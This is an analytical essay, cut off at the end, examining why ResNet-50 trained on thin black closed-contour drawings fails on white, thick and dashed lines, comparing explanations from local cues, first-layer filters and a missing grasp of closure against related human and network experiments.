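Each flanker has two ends. With N flankers, a closed drawing has 2N line ends and an open drawing has 2N + 2. If N is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 25, closed drawings have between 20 and 50 ends, and open drawings between 22 and 52. Only a total of 20 or 52 settles the matter. These two totals together make up 1/16 of all drawings, and for the rest one can only guess:

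1/16 + (15/16 × 1/2) = 17/32 ≈ 53%

This ignores flankers that the program cropped at the image border, and the cropping would make the count even less useful. So a plain count of line ends cannot explain either the 99.95% accuracy or BagNet-33's 90%.

Counting line ends would work much better on some of the fifteen test sets. Without flankers, a closed drawing has no line ends and an open one has two, so a retuned threshold would separate them perfectly. ResNet-50's success on small curvy contours and on polygons without flankers is therefore weak evidence that it had learned about closure. But counting line ends would also have worked perfectly on the largest curvy contours, where ResNet-50's accuracy fell.

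The set with one to four open curvy flankers is harder. If all four numbers are equally common, the same reasoning gives a maximum accuracy of 62.5% for counting line ends. ResNet-50 did well on this set, so it must have used something more informative than the number of line ends.

### Short edges in the flankers

The most direct evidence about the short-edge cue comes from a test set with asymmetric flankers, where the cue appears in both classes. Each two-segment flanker has one long and one short segment, so closed drawings also contain many line ends on short edges. BagNet-33 failed on this set, while ResNet-50 did well.

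A new threshold could not restore BagNet-33's accuracy, because the number of short edges varies from drawing to drawing. If half the flankers have two segments and every open contour adds one more line end on a short edge, a network that counted only these line ends would be about 56% accurate at the best threshold. This is a rough estimate, since the papers do not give the proportion of two-segment flankers.

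ResNet-50 therefore cannot have depended heavily on this cue. The first version of the preprint had left this question open. ResNet-50's accuracy on the trained style also supports this conclusion. It made about one error for every 200 that BagNet-33 made, although BagNet-33 trained for more rounds and on new drawings each time. ResNet-50 must have used information much more reliable than the evidence BagNet-33 could extract from small patches.

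A larger local cue is still possible. A patch 60 or 70 pixels wide could often include what comes after the short edge, which is one long segment and another free end on an asymmetric flanker, but at least one more corner on an open main contour. A cue of that size would still distinguish the two, and it might well fit within ResNet-50's effective receptive fields. To test this, one could train versions of BagNet with larger patches and find the size at which accuracy approaches 99.95%.

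### What dashes do to the cue

Dashing is the only change of line style that alters the cue itself, the line ends. A closed dashed contour consists of 20 dashes, each about 4 to 8 pixels long, so it has 40 line ends, although a contour that the experimenters label as closed should have none.

An open dashed contour has fewer line ends than a closed one. Its 60-degree gap removes six or seven of the 40 ends and creates at most two new ones where it cuts through a dash. The total is 34 for five-sixths of the possible gap positions and 36 for the rest. Opening a dashed contour therefore lowers the number of line ends by four or six, whereas opening a contour in the training drawings always raised it by two.

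If ResNet-50's output rose with the number of line ends, it would rank closed dashed drawings as more open than open ones. The best accuracy at any threshold would then be 50%, with an AUC close to 0, so the near-chance accuracy on dashed contours could hide a strong but reversed signal. The local-cue explanation therefore predicts the failure on this test set without any extra assumption about width or colour. It does assume that the network treats the end of a dash like the end of an ordinary line, which is uncertain because a dash has no corner and is far shorter than any flanker segment in the training set.

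ResNet-50's accuracy stayed high on a test set that added a closed dashed contour as a flanker to every drawing. If the network treats dashes as strong evidence for "open", this flanker should also have caused errors. Retuning the threshold could explain why it didn't. The dashed flanker adds 40 line ends to every drawing, so a network that counted ends would find 40 in a closed drawing and 42 in an open one, and a threshold of 41 would separate them perfectly. Retuning would not work for the asymmetric flankers, because their number varies.

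But this works only if the dashed flanker adds almost exactly the same amount to the output every time. Its 40 ends contribute 20 times as much as the two ends at the real gap. If the flanker's total contribution were normally distributed across drawings with a standard deviation of 1.5%, accuracy at the best threshold would fall to about 95%. With a standard deviation of 5%, it would fall to about 69%. Dashed contours vary in size and outline, so a network sensitive to the length of short edges would be unlikely to respond to all of them so uniformly.

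More likely, the dashes barely changed ResNet-50's output. Comparing the network's accuracy on this set at the original and retuned thresholds would test this. If the dashes shift the output by a large, constant amount, accuracy should be near 50% at the original threshold and high at the retuned one. If accuracy is high at both, the dashes had little effect, and the reversed ranking is probably not why the network failed on dashed main contours.

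## The explanation from filters that no longer respond

If ResNet-50 could detect lines properly only when they were thin and black, that alone might explain its failures on white and thick lines, whatever cue or rule it had learned. Its later layers may have learned a usable rule, even one about closure, but they would receive the wrong input for a new line style if the early filters respond properly to only one style.

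The results on the fifteen test sets fit this idea well. A smooth curve has a shape that never occurred in training, but its cross-section is the same as that of a training line, with about two pixels of black and a soft edge on either side. ResNet-50 coped with small and medium-sized curves. White and thick polygons have familiar shapes and an unfamiliar cross-section, and there its accuracy fell to near chance. A first-layer filter covers only 7 pixels, so a gentle curve looks much like a straight line at that scale, whereas a new width or colour changes most of what lies under the filter. (Dashes are a separate problem, because each dash keeps the trained width and colour.)

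### One filter and four kinds of line

The following calculation is idealised and is not a published result. It uses a filter whose weights vary only from left to right and follow one full wave of a cosine. The filter's frequency f is the number of waves per pixel, so at f = 0.2 the filter is 5 pixels wide. It has a positive stripe 2.5 pixels wide in the middle and a negative stripe half as wide on each side. The weights add up to zero, so plain grey produces no response.

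Place a vertical line of width w under the centre of the filter, and let c be its contrast, counted as positive for a line darker than the background. For lines no wider than the filter, the response is

R = c · ∫ cos(2πfx) dx = c · sin(πfw) / (πf)

where the integral runs from −w/2 to w/2. A line 2.5 pixels wide exactly covers the positive stripe, and the response is 1.59c, the highest this filter can give to a single dark line. A 5-pixel line also covers the negative stripes, which cancel the positive one, so the response is 0. A white line as far from the background as the black one gives −1.59c, and ReLU turns that into 0.

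In the test set with a white line between two black ones, each line was 1.5 pixels wide. A single black line 4.5 pixels wide would give a response of 0.49c. Changing its middle strip from black to grey subtracts the response to a 1.5-pixel black line (1.29c), and changing that strip from grey to white subtracts the same amount again, which leaves about −2.1c. The filter therefore responds at the centre of the triple line as it would to a white line, but more strongly.

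These figures are for a filter centred on the line. The network also applies the filter at positions to either side, where the response can be positive again.

| Line | Response at the centre | Highest output after ReLU | Where that output occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 2.5 pixels (trained) | 1.59c | 1.59c | One ridge along the centre |
| Black, 5 pixels | 0 | 0.80c | Two ridges, 2.5 pixels apart |
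| White, 2.5 pixels | −1.59c | 0.80c | Two ridges, 5 pixels apart |
| Black-white-black, 4.5 pixels | −2.1c | 2.0c | Two ridges, about 3.5 pixels apart |

So "no longer respond" is slightly too strong. The filter does produce output for the new lines, but as a pair of parallel ridges where training always produced one. (ResNet-50's first layer moves two pixels at a time, so it would record closely spaced ridges only roughly.)

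Doubled ridges could make even a network that follows contours correctly fail. If filters in other directions respond around the ends of an open line, the two ridges join into a closed loop. Every flanker in the new style would then be a long, thin loop. A drawing with N flankers would contain N + 2 loops if the main contour is closed, because that contour has an inner and an outer outline, and N + 1 loops if it is open. Because the number of flankers varies, even the best threshold on the number of loops would give only about 53% accuracy, as with a count of line ends. This is a possibility rather than a finding about ResNet-50, but it means that a network could integrate contours and still score near chance.

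### Other filters do respond

ResNet-50 has 64 filters in its first layer, so one unresponsive filter seems a poor explanation for the failure. The cosine filter with the sign of every weight reversed gives 1.59c for a white line. A coarser filter, with one full wave spread over 7 pixels, gives 2.01c for the trained line and 1.74c for a black line twice as wide, a loss of only 13%. If the first layer contains filters like these, information about the new lines passes through it, and it is unclear why the network's answer would not depend on that information.

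For white lines, a fairly convincing reply is that the light-line filter still works, but fine-tuning on black lines never gave its output enough weight. Suppose a later unit multiplies the output of a dark-line filter by a weight a and that of a light-line filter by a weight b, and adds the results. Training changes a weight only when the output it multiplies is above zero. On a black line, the dark-line filter has a high output and the light-line filter has none at the centre, so fine-tuning adjusts a and largely leaves b at its pretrained value. If both weights start at 0.1 and training raises a to 1, a white line ends up with a tenth of the influence of a black one.

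In practice, a light-line filter also gives weaker outputs beside a black line, so b would change somewhat, in ways that suit black lines. Pretraining could also have given a and b similar effects, since photographs contain both light objects on dark backgrounds and dark objects on light ones, but nothing in the fine-tuning drawings would keep those effects similar.

The reply works less well for width. The coarse filter responds to both thin and thick black lines, so fine-tuning on thin lines would adjust its connections too, and the network should then tolerate thicker lines to some extent without further training. Yet ResNet-50 was near chance on all three new widths. For the reply to hold, the network must have depended mainly on fine filters, or its later layers must have needed fine and coarse filters to respond in a particular ratio. In the example, that ratio is 0.79 for the trained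 line and 0 at the centre of the thick one.

The simple version of this explanation also doesn't easily account for the results on lines without soft grey edges. A hard-edged line 2 or 3 pixels wide gives 1.51c in the 5-pixel filter, only 5% below the trained response, but ResNet-50's accuracy dropped noticeably on this set. If the explanation is right, the drop would have to come from filters sensitive to finer detail, or from later layers that magnify small differences.

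### When a white drawing is an exact negative

The experimenters probably rescaled the pixel values of each drawing separately, but their brief description could also mean that they used one pair of constants for the whole collection. The difference matters, and their code would show which method they used.

Rescaling each drawing separately removes all information about how strongly the lines contrast with the background. Dark grey lines come out exactly like black ones, so a network that recognises drawings with black lines could not fail on them. White lines come out with the same values as black lines but the opposite sign, even though white was further from the background. On a scale from 0 to 255, the background had a brightness of 118, so white was 137 levels above it and black was 118 below.

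Under that reading, the white-line set is a test on negative images, and multiplying all 9,408 weights in the first layer by −1 would cancel the reversal in the images. The first layer would then produce the same output for a white drawing as it originally did for the same drawing in black, and every later value would match too. Accuracy on white lines would return to about 99.95% without any change to the other 49 layers.

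That strongly supports the explanation from filters, at least for colour. However, the same fix would also work for a network that looked for short edges or used any other rule. It shows that the fault can be repaired at the start of the network, but it is no evidence that the rule used in later layers has anything to do with closure.

Thick lines have no such exact remedy. Separate rescaling makes the problem worse because it lowers the contrast of a double-width line by about a quarter, which would reduce the two ridges in the table from 0.80c to about 0.6c. Shrinking the whole drawing by half would return a 5-pixel line to the trained width, but it would also halve the gaps, to between 10 and 25 pixels, and shorten the flankers' segments enough that they resemble the edges beside a gap.

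If the experimenters instead used constants for the whole collection, thick lines would keep their contrast and white lines would be 16% stronger than black ones. Reversing the first layer's weights would then only approximately restore accuracy.

### Normalisation set for black lines

ResNet-50 rescales again inside the network. After each convolution comes a step called batch normalisation, which takes each response x in a map and computes

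y = (x − m) / s

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the responses in that map. The network then multiplies y by a learned constant, adds another, and usually applies ReLU. During training, m and s come from the current batch of drawings. During testing, the network normally uses stored averages from training, so after fine-tuning they describe maps of thin black lines.

To see how this affects a new style, suppose that 5% of the positions in a map lie on a line and give a response of 1.6, while the rest give 0. The mean is then 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.35. This example is invented and leaves out the learned constants.

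| Response on the line | Output with stored values (line / background) | Output with recomputed values (line / background) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, trained style | 4.4 / 0 | 4.4 / 0 |
| 0.4, weakened | 0.9 / 0 | 4.4 / 0 |
| −1.6, reversed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |

A line that gives a quarter of the usual response stays weak as long as the network uses the stored mean and standard deviation. Recomputing them on drawings in the new style fully restores the response. For a reversed line, recomputing leaves only a faint background with a gap where the line should be, so the network still lacks the positive ridge it had in training. Such mismatches can build up because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

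This suggests an experiment that requires no change to the weights. One would run unlabelled white and thick drawings through ResNet-50, replace the stored means and standard deviations with those computed from the drawings, and measure accuracy again. A large recovery on thick lines would mean that the useful responses were still there but at the wrong strength. A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, because recomputing these statistics cannot merge two ridges into one.

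### Measuring the fall by degrees

If a filter like the cosine one were responsible, accuracy should fall gradually as lines become thinner or thicker than 2.5 pixels. The filter's response is 1.51c at 2 and 3 pixels, 0.94c at 1 and 4 pixels, and 0 at 5. Accuracy need not follow these numbers closely, because a network can tolerate weak responses up to a point and then fail suddenly. But testing widths in small steps would at least show where the failure begins, which the three widths tested cannot show because accuracy is near chance at all of them.

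*Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) provides a suitable tool for handwritten digits. It adds measurements and controlled alterations to MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images. The program enlarges a digit fourfold, converts it to pure black and white, and finds the centre line of each stroke. It calculates the stroke's thickness as twice the average distance from the centre line to the nearest edge. It then thins or thickens the stroke by an amount proportional to that thickness and shrinks the image back to its original size. Castro and colleagues thinned digits by about 70% and thickened them by about 100%, and judged that most of the results looked very plausible.

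The same changes to a 2.5-pixel line would give widths of 0.75 and 5 pixels. In the idealised filter, the thin line would produce 45% of the trained response and the thick line would produce none at its centre, so thinning should do less damage than thickening. A network that relied on coarser filters would show the opposite pattern, because in the 7-pixel filter the thin line produces about 37% of the trained response and the thick line 87%.

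Ordinary MNIST would make this test too easy, because its digits already vary considerably in thickness. An experimenter can use the measurements to pick training digits of nearly equal thickness and then vary the thickness in steps. Very thin strokes would still be a problem, because a stroke narrower than one pixel comes out grey when the program shrinks the image, so its contrast changes along with its width.

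Baker and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of reversed contrast directly when they showed silhouettes to VGG-19. The network recognised far fewer white shapes on black than black shapes on white, which are their negatives. But it did almost as badly on red shapes on white, even though red is never brighter than white in any of the three colour channels. A new colour can therefore greatly reduce recognition without reversing the contrast. The comparison with line drawings is loose, because the shapes were filled and the network was trained on photographs.

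### What a failure can tell us about ability

Psychologists and linguists have long separated competence from performance, a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* describes competence as roughly what one can do under favourable conditions, and performance as what one actually does when extraneous factors interfere. Its extreme example is someone who still has the ability to read but cannot read the page because their view is blocked.

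Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to machines, asking when a strange machine failure reflects a deep difference from people in underlying capacity and when it is only superficial or peripheral. For line drawings, a rule about closure would be the competence, and filters fitted to thin black lines would be the peripheral obstacle. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's argument together with work by Hu and Frank, who found that incidental task demands can mask what a model can do.

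Funke and colleagues, who ran the closed-contour experiment, became more cautious about this over time. In their 2019 conference paper, they wrote of open and closed contours that "our model did not learn this concept", and they repeated the claim in a figure caption in the 2020 preprint.

The main text of *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* draws a different conclusion. The team still thinks the failures suggest that the network solves the task differently from people, but adds, citing Firestone, that "it is equally difficult to prove that the model does not understand the concept". The revision was incomplete, since a figure caption in the same article still reports that the network did not learn closedness.

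The later wording is better, because the filter calculation describes how a network with a sound rule can fail. Still, one could excuse any failure by saying that the network has a hidden competence, so that claim needs independent evidence. ResNet-50's near-perfect accuracy on thin black lines, its most favourable condition, isn't such evidence, because a network could get the same score using rules that never involve a closed contour. The evidence would have to come from examining the network's internal workings.

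### Reading closure from the inner layers

To test the explanation from filters, one could check whether a simple classifier can still tell open from closed drawings using the inner layers' responses instead of the final output.

One would freeze all the weights of the fine-tuned ResNet-50, run drawings in a new style through it, and record the maps at the end of each of its four stages. Averaging each map into one number, as the network does before its last layer, gives 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers per drawing at the four stages, respectively. One could then train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, on some of the drawings and test it on the rest. Both drawings in each open and closed pair should go into the same group, so that the classifier never learns from a near-copy of a test drawing.

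If the classifier learns from black lines and still works on white ones, the inner layers represent both styles in much the same way, and the fault lies close to the final output. If it works on white lines only after learning from white lines, the information would be present but in a form that the original output layer cannot use, as one would expect if fine-tuning had connected only the dark-line filters. If the classifier can detect closure from an early stage but not from a later one, the network loses that information between them.

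A high score would need careful interpretation. Units at the end of the first stage have receptive fields 35 pixels wide, about the size of BagNet-33's patches, so a classifier there could succeed by finding short edges next to the gap. Flankers with one long and one short segment, drawn in the new style, would make that cue much less useful. Repeating the test on ResNet-50 as it was before fine-tuning would also help. If the scores are equally good, the classifier is probably using general features learned from photographs rather than a rule that ResNet-50 learned from the drawings.

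Funke and colleagues' 2018 experiment with VGG-19 resembles this test, because only the network's output stage learned to judge closure. VGG-19's scores on dark and light lines were close on a plain background and equal, at 64%, with photographs behind the lines. But its inner filters were never fine-tuned on black drawings, a step that may have caused ResNet-50's failure.

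## The explanation from a missing grasp of closure

ResNet-50 may have failed on new line styles because it never learned what makes a contour closed. Training strengthened whatever features correlated with the labels, and all of those features came from drawings with thin black lines. On this view, it makes little difference whether the features were short edges or long stretches of line. The network learned how open and closed drawings look in one style, which did not help it recognise them in another.

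### Closure as a relation

A contour is closed if each of its pieces ends where the next one starts, all the way round, regardless of what the pieces look like.

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker and three co-authors call a relation abstract if a system can detect it whatever things it relates. Black pixels between two clusters of white pixels form a concrete relation, because it is tied to those colours. An "ABA" pattern, where A and B can be any two values, is abstract. A drawn line has this pattern in cross-section, with background on both sides. A filter that responds only to black between grey detects only the concrete relation, so it misses the same line in white.

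Baker and his co-authors doubt that convolutional networks acquire abstract relations. Such a network computes everything from particular colours in particular places, which is enough for a vast number of concrete relations and for recognising photographs well. They argue that separating a relation from the things it relates may require something closer to symbols. Puebla and Bowers hold a similar view of the same-different task.

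If they are right, near-perfect accuracy on black lines and near-chance accuracy on white ones is what one should expect.

### How people join line pieces

Human vision first detects short oriented pieces of line separately, then links them through contour integration. *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery* (2025) traces the best-known model of this linking step, the association field, to work by Field and colleagues in the early 1990s. Roughly, two neighbouring pieces support each other if they could lie on one smooth curve. According to *The Effect of Local Orientation Change on the Detection of Contours*, Field's experiments showed that detecting a contour depends heavily on the relative orientation, length and separation of its pieces.

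When every line in a drawing turns white, the angles and distances between neighbouring pieces stay the same, so the linking step can still use them if an earlier step finds white pieces as well as black ones. Human vision evidently has such a step, since people in the closed-contour experiment did about as well on white lines as on black.

People are less tolerant when the style varies along a single contour. Hall, Bourke and Guo (2014), in *Low Level Constraints on Dynamic Contour Path Integration*, flashed five short bars one after another along a path towards a faint target bar. Giving the five bars random colours or contrasts made the target harder to detect. Persike and Meinhardt (2015), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Similarity and Dissimilarity on Contour Integration*, built contours from small striped patches and varied how fine the stripes were. This is the nearest human counterpart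 to a change of line width. People found an aligned contour much more easily when its patches matched than when all the patches in the display differed. They could scarcely see a contour when the patches matched but were not aligned. In ResNet-50's tests, however, all the lines in a drawing changed in the same way, so neither result is a reason to expect people to have trouble with those drawings.

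A contour can continue smoothly without being closed, as an S-shaped curve does. *The development of contour processing* describes closure as a pattern among more than two elements. In one experiment it reviews, researchers added aligned elements to a circle one at a time, and the circle became easier to detect only once it was complete. A later comparison of circles with S-shaped contours suggests that closure itself contributes to this advantage, which some vision scientists had doubted.

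Dashes interfere with people's perception of closure less than the strict definition implies. *Perceptual Grouping of Closed Contours Is Disrupted by the Interpretation of the Scene Layout* notes, citing Elder and Zucker, that even fragments of a closed contour can look closed.

### A dot inside or outside a contour

To test whether networks can learn a relation that depends on closure, Baker and his co-authors drew one closed, wobbly contour among 22 open fragments and added a red dot. The network had to classify the dot as inside or outside the closed contour. They made the fragments by cutting contours of the same kind down to 25–50% of their length, so detecting a nearby curve was not enough to solve the task.

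They used ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much shallower network, both pretrained on ImageNet photographs. When they trained only AlexNet's last layer, it scored 51.0%, so the features it learned from photographs were not enough for the task. They then trained all the weights in both networks and tested them on three new kinds of contour without further training.

| Test images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
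|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 74% | 99.8% |
| Wobblier contours, shaped by 16 control points instead of 10 | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares and parts of squares | 65% | 59.7% |
| Closed contour spanning 80% of the image instead of 17–33% | 57% | 60.0% |

Six students did the same task without being told the rule. They saw each image for half a second, answered "Category 1" or "Category 2", and learned whether they had been right. Their accuracy was close to its best after 50 trials, and on the three new kinds of contour it did not differ significantly from its level at the end of training. Although the sample was small and five of the students had already done a same-different experiment, which may have led them to look for relations, they learned from 150 images something that ResNet-50 did not learn from 1,800.

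ResNet-50's fall from 99.8% is the strongest evidence that a network can master a task about closed contours without learning the relation behind it. The size of the fall is less certain. The first two tests had only 60 images each, and pure guessing on 60 images scores between about 37% and 63% in 19 out of 20 cases. ResNet-50's result on squares is therefore compatible with guessing, while its result on the wobblier contours is clearly better than that. (A score of 59.7% is not actually possible on 60 images, so the figure may contain a slip.)

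Baker and his co-authors also do not mention retuning the decision threshold. In a companion experiment on counting the sides of polygons, AlexNet scored 50% on new shapes because it gave the same answer for every image. A similar shift toward one answer could account for part of the fall in accuracy on the inside-outside task.

The large contours were meant to test whether the networks simply answered "inside" whenever the dot was close to a line. Both networks did badly on them, as they would if they used this shortcut. But when the experimenters moved the dot to every possible position in two sample images, AlexNet's mistakes did not follow the nearby lines in any obvious way. When the closed contour was the only thing in the image, AlexNet answered "inside" for most positions outside it, including three of the four corners, which is hard to reconcile with any grasp of enclosure. The analysis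 covers only AlexNet, though, whose accuracy had never exceeded 74%, and ResNet-50 might have learned something better.

### Polygons with missing pieces

Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether networks can recognise shapes despite gaps in their outlines. They took nine networks pretrained on photographs, gave each a new last layer, and trained only that layer to name polygons with 3 to 12 sides. They then removed the middle 10% to 90% of each side, leaving the corners.

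Accuracy dropped sharply as soon as 10% of each side was missing. It stayed well above chance (10%) until 20% to 30% of each side was missing, then fell quickly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks do not complete contours as people do and may depend heavily on local features.

This is weaker evidence than the inside-outside experiment. The complete polygons in the test were the same 320 images used to train the last layer, so at the first drop the outlines went from complete to broken and the images also went from familiar to unfamiliar. Testing the networks on new complete polygons would have separated the two effects. The task also required the networks to distinguish numbers of sides rather than detect closure, and telling 11 sides from 12 is hard even for people. Even on complete polygons, some networks could barely do it, and ResNet-50 scored only somewhat above 70%.

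People also recognise objects less well when parts of the contour are missing. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people fragmented outlines of everyday objects, with 12 possible answers. The participants scored nearly perfectly on whole outlines but were right only about half the time when 35% of the fragments remained. A steep drop at the very first gap would set the networks apart from people, but Zhang and colleagues have no human scores to compare at that point.

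The polygon study is mainly relevant to the dashed contours in ResNet-50's tests, which were missing half their outline. In the study, accuracy fell quickly when far less of the outline was missing.

### A feedforward network that integrates contours

The best opposing evidence comes from Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*. A feedforward network, such as ResNet-50, passes information only from the first layer towards the last. Many vision scientists had assumed that contour integration also requires connections within a layer or signals back from later layers.

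Each image contained 256 small striped patches. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a hidden path. Each of these images had a counterpart with patches in the same places but with those 12 oriented randomly, so the two could not be told apart by the number or position of the patches. Doshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses of each layer to see which layers, if any, could be used to detect the path.

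| Network | Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None (random weights) | Below 60% |
| AlexNet | Photographs | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | About 69% |
| Vision transformer, which relates distant image patches directly | Photographs | 58% |
| AlexNet | Photographs, then fine-tuning on contours | 94.3% |

Training on photographs was not enough for the networks to do the task, but AlexNet, the only one in the table that was fine-tuned on it, succeeded. To check that AlexNet used the alignment, the experimenters shifted the path's patches sideways by up to 8 pixels. Neighbouring patches were still close together and pointed in similar directions, but they no longer formed a smooth line, and accuracy fell to near chance.

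Large receptive fields also mattered. Versions of AlexNet whose last convolutional units had receptive fields of only 11 to 33 pixels reached between 52% and 71% when the classifier read from that layer. The ordinary version, with 195-pixel fields, reached 89%. In the closed-contour task, BagNet-33 came close to 90% with 33-pixel patches, so the striped-patch task leaves much less room for local shortcuts.

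Doshi and colleagues then compared the network with people one image pair at a time. Participants saw both images of a pair, each for half a second, and chose the one with the path. The analysis covered 78 people and 1,000 pairs, with paths that ranged from nearly straight to very crooked. For the network, the strength of the contour signal was

signal = (output for the image with the path − output for its twin) / 2

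If the network had learned to join patches as people do, this signal should be strong for the pairs that most people got right. For a network fine-tuned on many curvatures, the signal's correlation with human accuracy was only 0.19, because the network also detected crooked paths that people missed. For a network fine-tuned only on gentle curves, with turns of about 20 degrees between patches, the correlation was 0.77. The highest correlation possible, given how consistent the human answers were, was about 0.79.

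That match is impressive, but the experimenters tried 16 narrow ranges of curvature and used the human data to pick the best one. With 1,000 pairs, this selection can hardly have produced the correlation by itself. The match also appeared only after fine-tuning on the task, so it does not show that networks learn human-like contour integration from photographs.

It does show that a feedforward convolutional network can learn to join aligned pieces across a large part of an image, so any argument that ResNet-50 must have missed the relation because of its architecture looks weak. Doshi and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks may fail on laboratory displays partly because the displays look so unlike photographs, which is close to the explanation from filters.

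In a further experiment, they trained VGG-19 eight times on a different grouping task. One run failed to learn properly, and only about two of the other seven clearly showed the human-like effect. Training the same architecture again can therefore give a different result, and the claim that ResNet-50 never learned closure rests on one trained network.

### Corners that suggest a triangle

Networks may also learn something about closure without training on line drawings. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied Inception, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They showed it complete triangles, triangles with only the corners left, and the same corners rotated out of alignment.

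They treated the responses of the network's second-to-last layer as a list of numbers, and measured how similar two such lists were by the cosine of the angle between them. The closure score is

C = similarity(aligned corners, complete triangle) − similarity(turned corners, complete triangle)

A positive score means that the network's response to a complete triangle is more similar to its response to aligned corners than to its response to turned corners. The complete triangle always had a different rotation and position from the corners, so overlapping pixels could not produce the effect.

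Inception's score was positive and rose as the corners grew longer. The same network trained on random noise, or on photographs with their pixels shuffled, scored about zero. With random weights, the network still had a small positive score, so part of the effect comes from the convolutional architecture and the rest from learning about real scenes.

Kim and colleagues were partly replying to an earlier study by Baker and others, in which a network classified incomplete rectangles as fat or thin. Pixels along the missing edges had no measurable effect on the network's classifications, though they do affect people's. Kim and colleagues objected that completion should appear in a network's internal responses, not necessarily in its sensitivity to particular pixels. Both findings can be true, because a network may represent a pattern that barely affects its final output.

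The result is also compatible with the sharp drop for incomplete polygons. Suppose the similarity to a complete triangle is 0.6 for aligned corners and 0.4 for turned ones. The closure score is then a substantial 0.2, but a classifier fitted to complete triangles could still reject both. Even the triangles with the longest corners were missing half of each side, the same proportion as in ResNet-50's dashed contours. ResNet-50 might therefore retain some information about a dashed shape even though its final answers were near chance.

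### Changes of shape and changes of style

None of these experiments trained a network on one line width or colour and tested it on another. Baker and his co-authors changed the shape and size of the contours. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the contours, and used both black and white backgrounds in training as well as in testing. Kim and colleagues compared only images with the same background colour. The striped patches in the 2025 study all had the same stripe width, and Doshi and colleagues leave variations in it for future work.

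The experiments can therefore show whether networks tend to learn relations. They explain the failures on thick and white lines only if a network without the relation would fail on these lines in particular. ResNet-50's results in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* cast doubt on that assumption. A network that had only memorised features of the training polygons should also struggle with unfamiliar shapes, as ResNet-50 did in the inside-outside task. In the closed-contour task, however, ResNet-50 had little trouble with most unfamiliar shapes.

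ResNet-50's good performance on the test set with one to four open curvy flankers is especially hard to explain without some grasp of closure. In training, a long line with a free end always meant "open", because flankers were at most 128 pixels long. The curvy flankers are longer, about 131 pixels even without their wobble, and they appear in both classes. A network that looked for long lines with free ends would therefore find at least one in every drawing, and no threshold would fix this because the number of flankers varies. ResNet-50 may have used a remaining difference in size, since the main contour was usually larger than the flankers. If it didn't, it had learned something fairly close to closure, at least for thin black lines.

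The explanation from a missing grasp of closure fits ResNet-50 less well than it fits the networks in the inside-outside experiment. It could still be right if ResNet-50 learned features that carry over from one shape to another but depend on the cross-section of the line. In that case, though, most of the explanation would be the same as the one about filters.

### A correct rule that fails on thick lines

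A network that grasps closure could still fail when the lines get thicker, as an exact rule for telling inside from outside shows. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) proved in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* that a feedforward convolutional network of practical size can apply this rule to any closed curve one pixel wide. There are more than 10⁴⁷ such curves in a 32-by-32-pixel image.

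The rule draws a horizontal ray from a pixel to the right-hand edge of the image and counts how often it crosses the curve. An odd number means inside and an even number means outside. To ignore places where the ray only touches the curve, the rule compares the ray with the row of pixels just below it:

n = Σₖ X(i, k) · X(i + 1, k)

Here X is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, i is the pixel's row, and k runs from the pixel to the edge. If n is odd, the pixel is inside the curve.

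For a pixel inside a square outline with walls one pixel thick, the ray and the row below it both meet the right-hand wall in one column, so n is 1 and the answer is correct. With walls two pixels thick, they both meet it in two columns, so n is 2 and the rule classifies every pixel inside the square as outside. At three pixels the rule works again, and at four it fails. These results for thicker walls follow from the formula of Villalobos and colleagues, who did not test them. A change of colour need not cause the same error. If a white line had the value −1 instead of 1, each product would still be 1 and the count would not change.

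Training may not find such a rule even if the network can represent it. The best feedforward networks that Villalobos and colleagues trained scored almost 100% on new curves from the family they had learned, but failed on other families. Some units in one of these networks responded to closely spaced parallel lines, and others to the empty space in the middle of a spiral. These are features of the training curves, much as the missing-relation explanation predicts. Again, the curves changed in shape, but the lines stayed one pixel wide.

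Whether the exact rule counts as a grasp of closure depends on the definition. It handles every possible shape, which is more than anyone has shown for ResNet-50. But it isn't abstract by the standard of Baker and his co-authors, because it works only for certain line widths. If failing on a new width means, by definition, that a network lacks the abstract relation, then saying it lacks the relation only restates the failure. The claim explains the failure only if it means that ResNet-50 had no rule about closure even for thin black lines.

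That claim can be tested without changing the line style. The test would use thin black polygons as before, but the flankers would be open polygons of three to nine segments, varying in number and made by the same procedure as the open main contour. Both classes would then contain long lines, free ends and short edges. If ResNet-50 still told the classes apart, it would be hard to maintain that it had learned nothing about closure, however badly it did on white lines.

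## Whether training on more line styles closes the gap

The obvious remedy for a network trained only on thin black lines is to train it on other line styles too, a form of augmentation. If half of the closed-contour drawings had white lines, a network that relied on detecting "a closed black line about 2.5 pixels thick" would make mistakes that training would correct.

Whether training on more line styles works depends on what counts as success. The network might do well on a style it was trained on, such as white lines. It might also do well on a held-out style, one used only for testing. Or it might learn a rule that holds for any drawing, whatever its shapes and lines. A network that achieves one of these may not achieve the next.

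### What the three explanations predict

| Explanation | Styles included in training | Held-out styles | Any drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local cues | Works | Probably works, since a line end on a short edge looks similar in most styles | Fails where the cue misleads |
| Filters that no longer respond | Works | Works between trained styles, but not far outside them | Works if the later layers have a rule about closure |
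| Missing grasp of closure | Works | Works only for styles that resemble a trained one | Fails |

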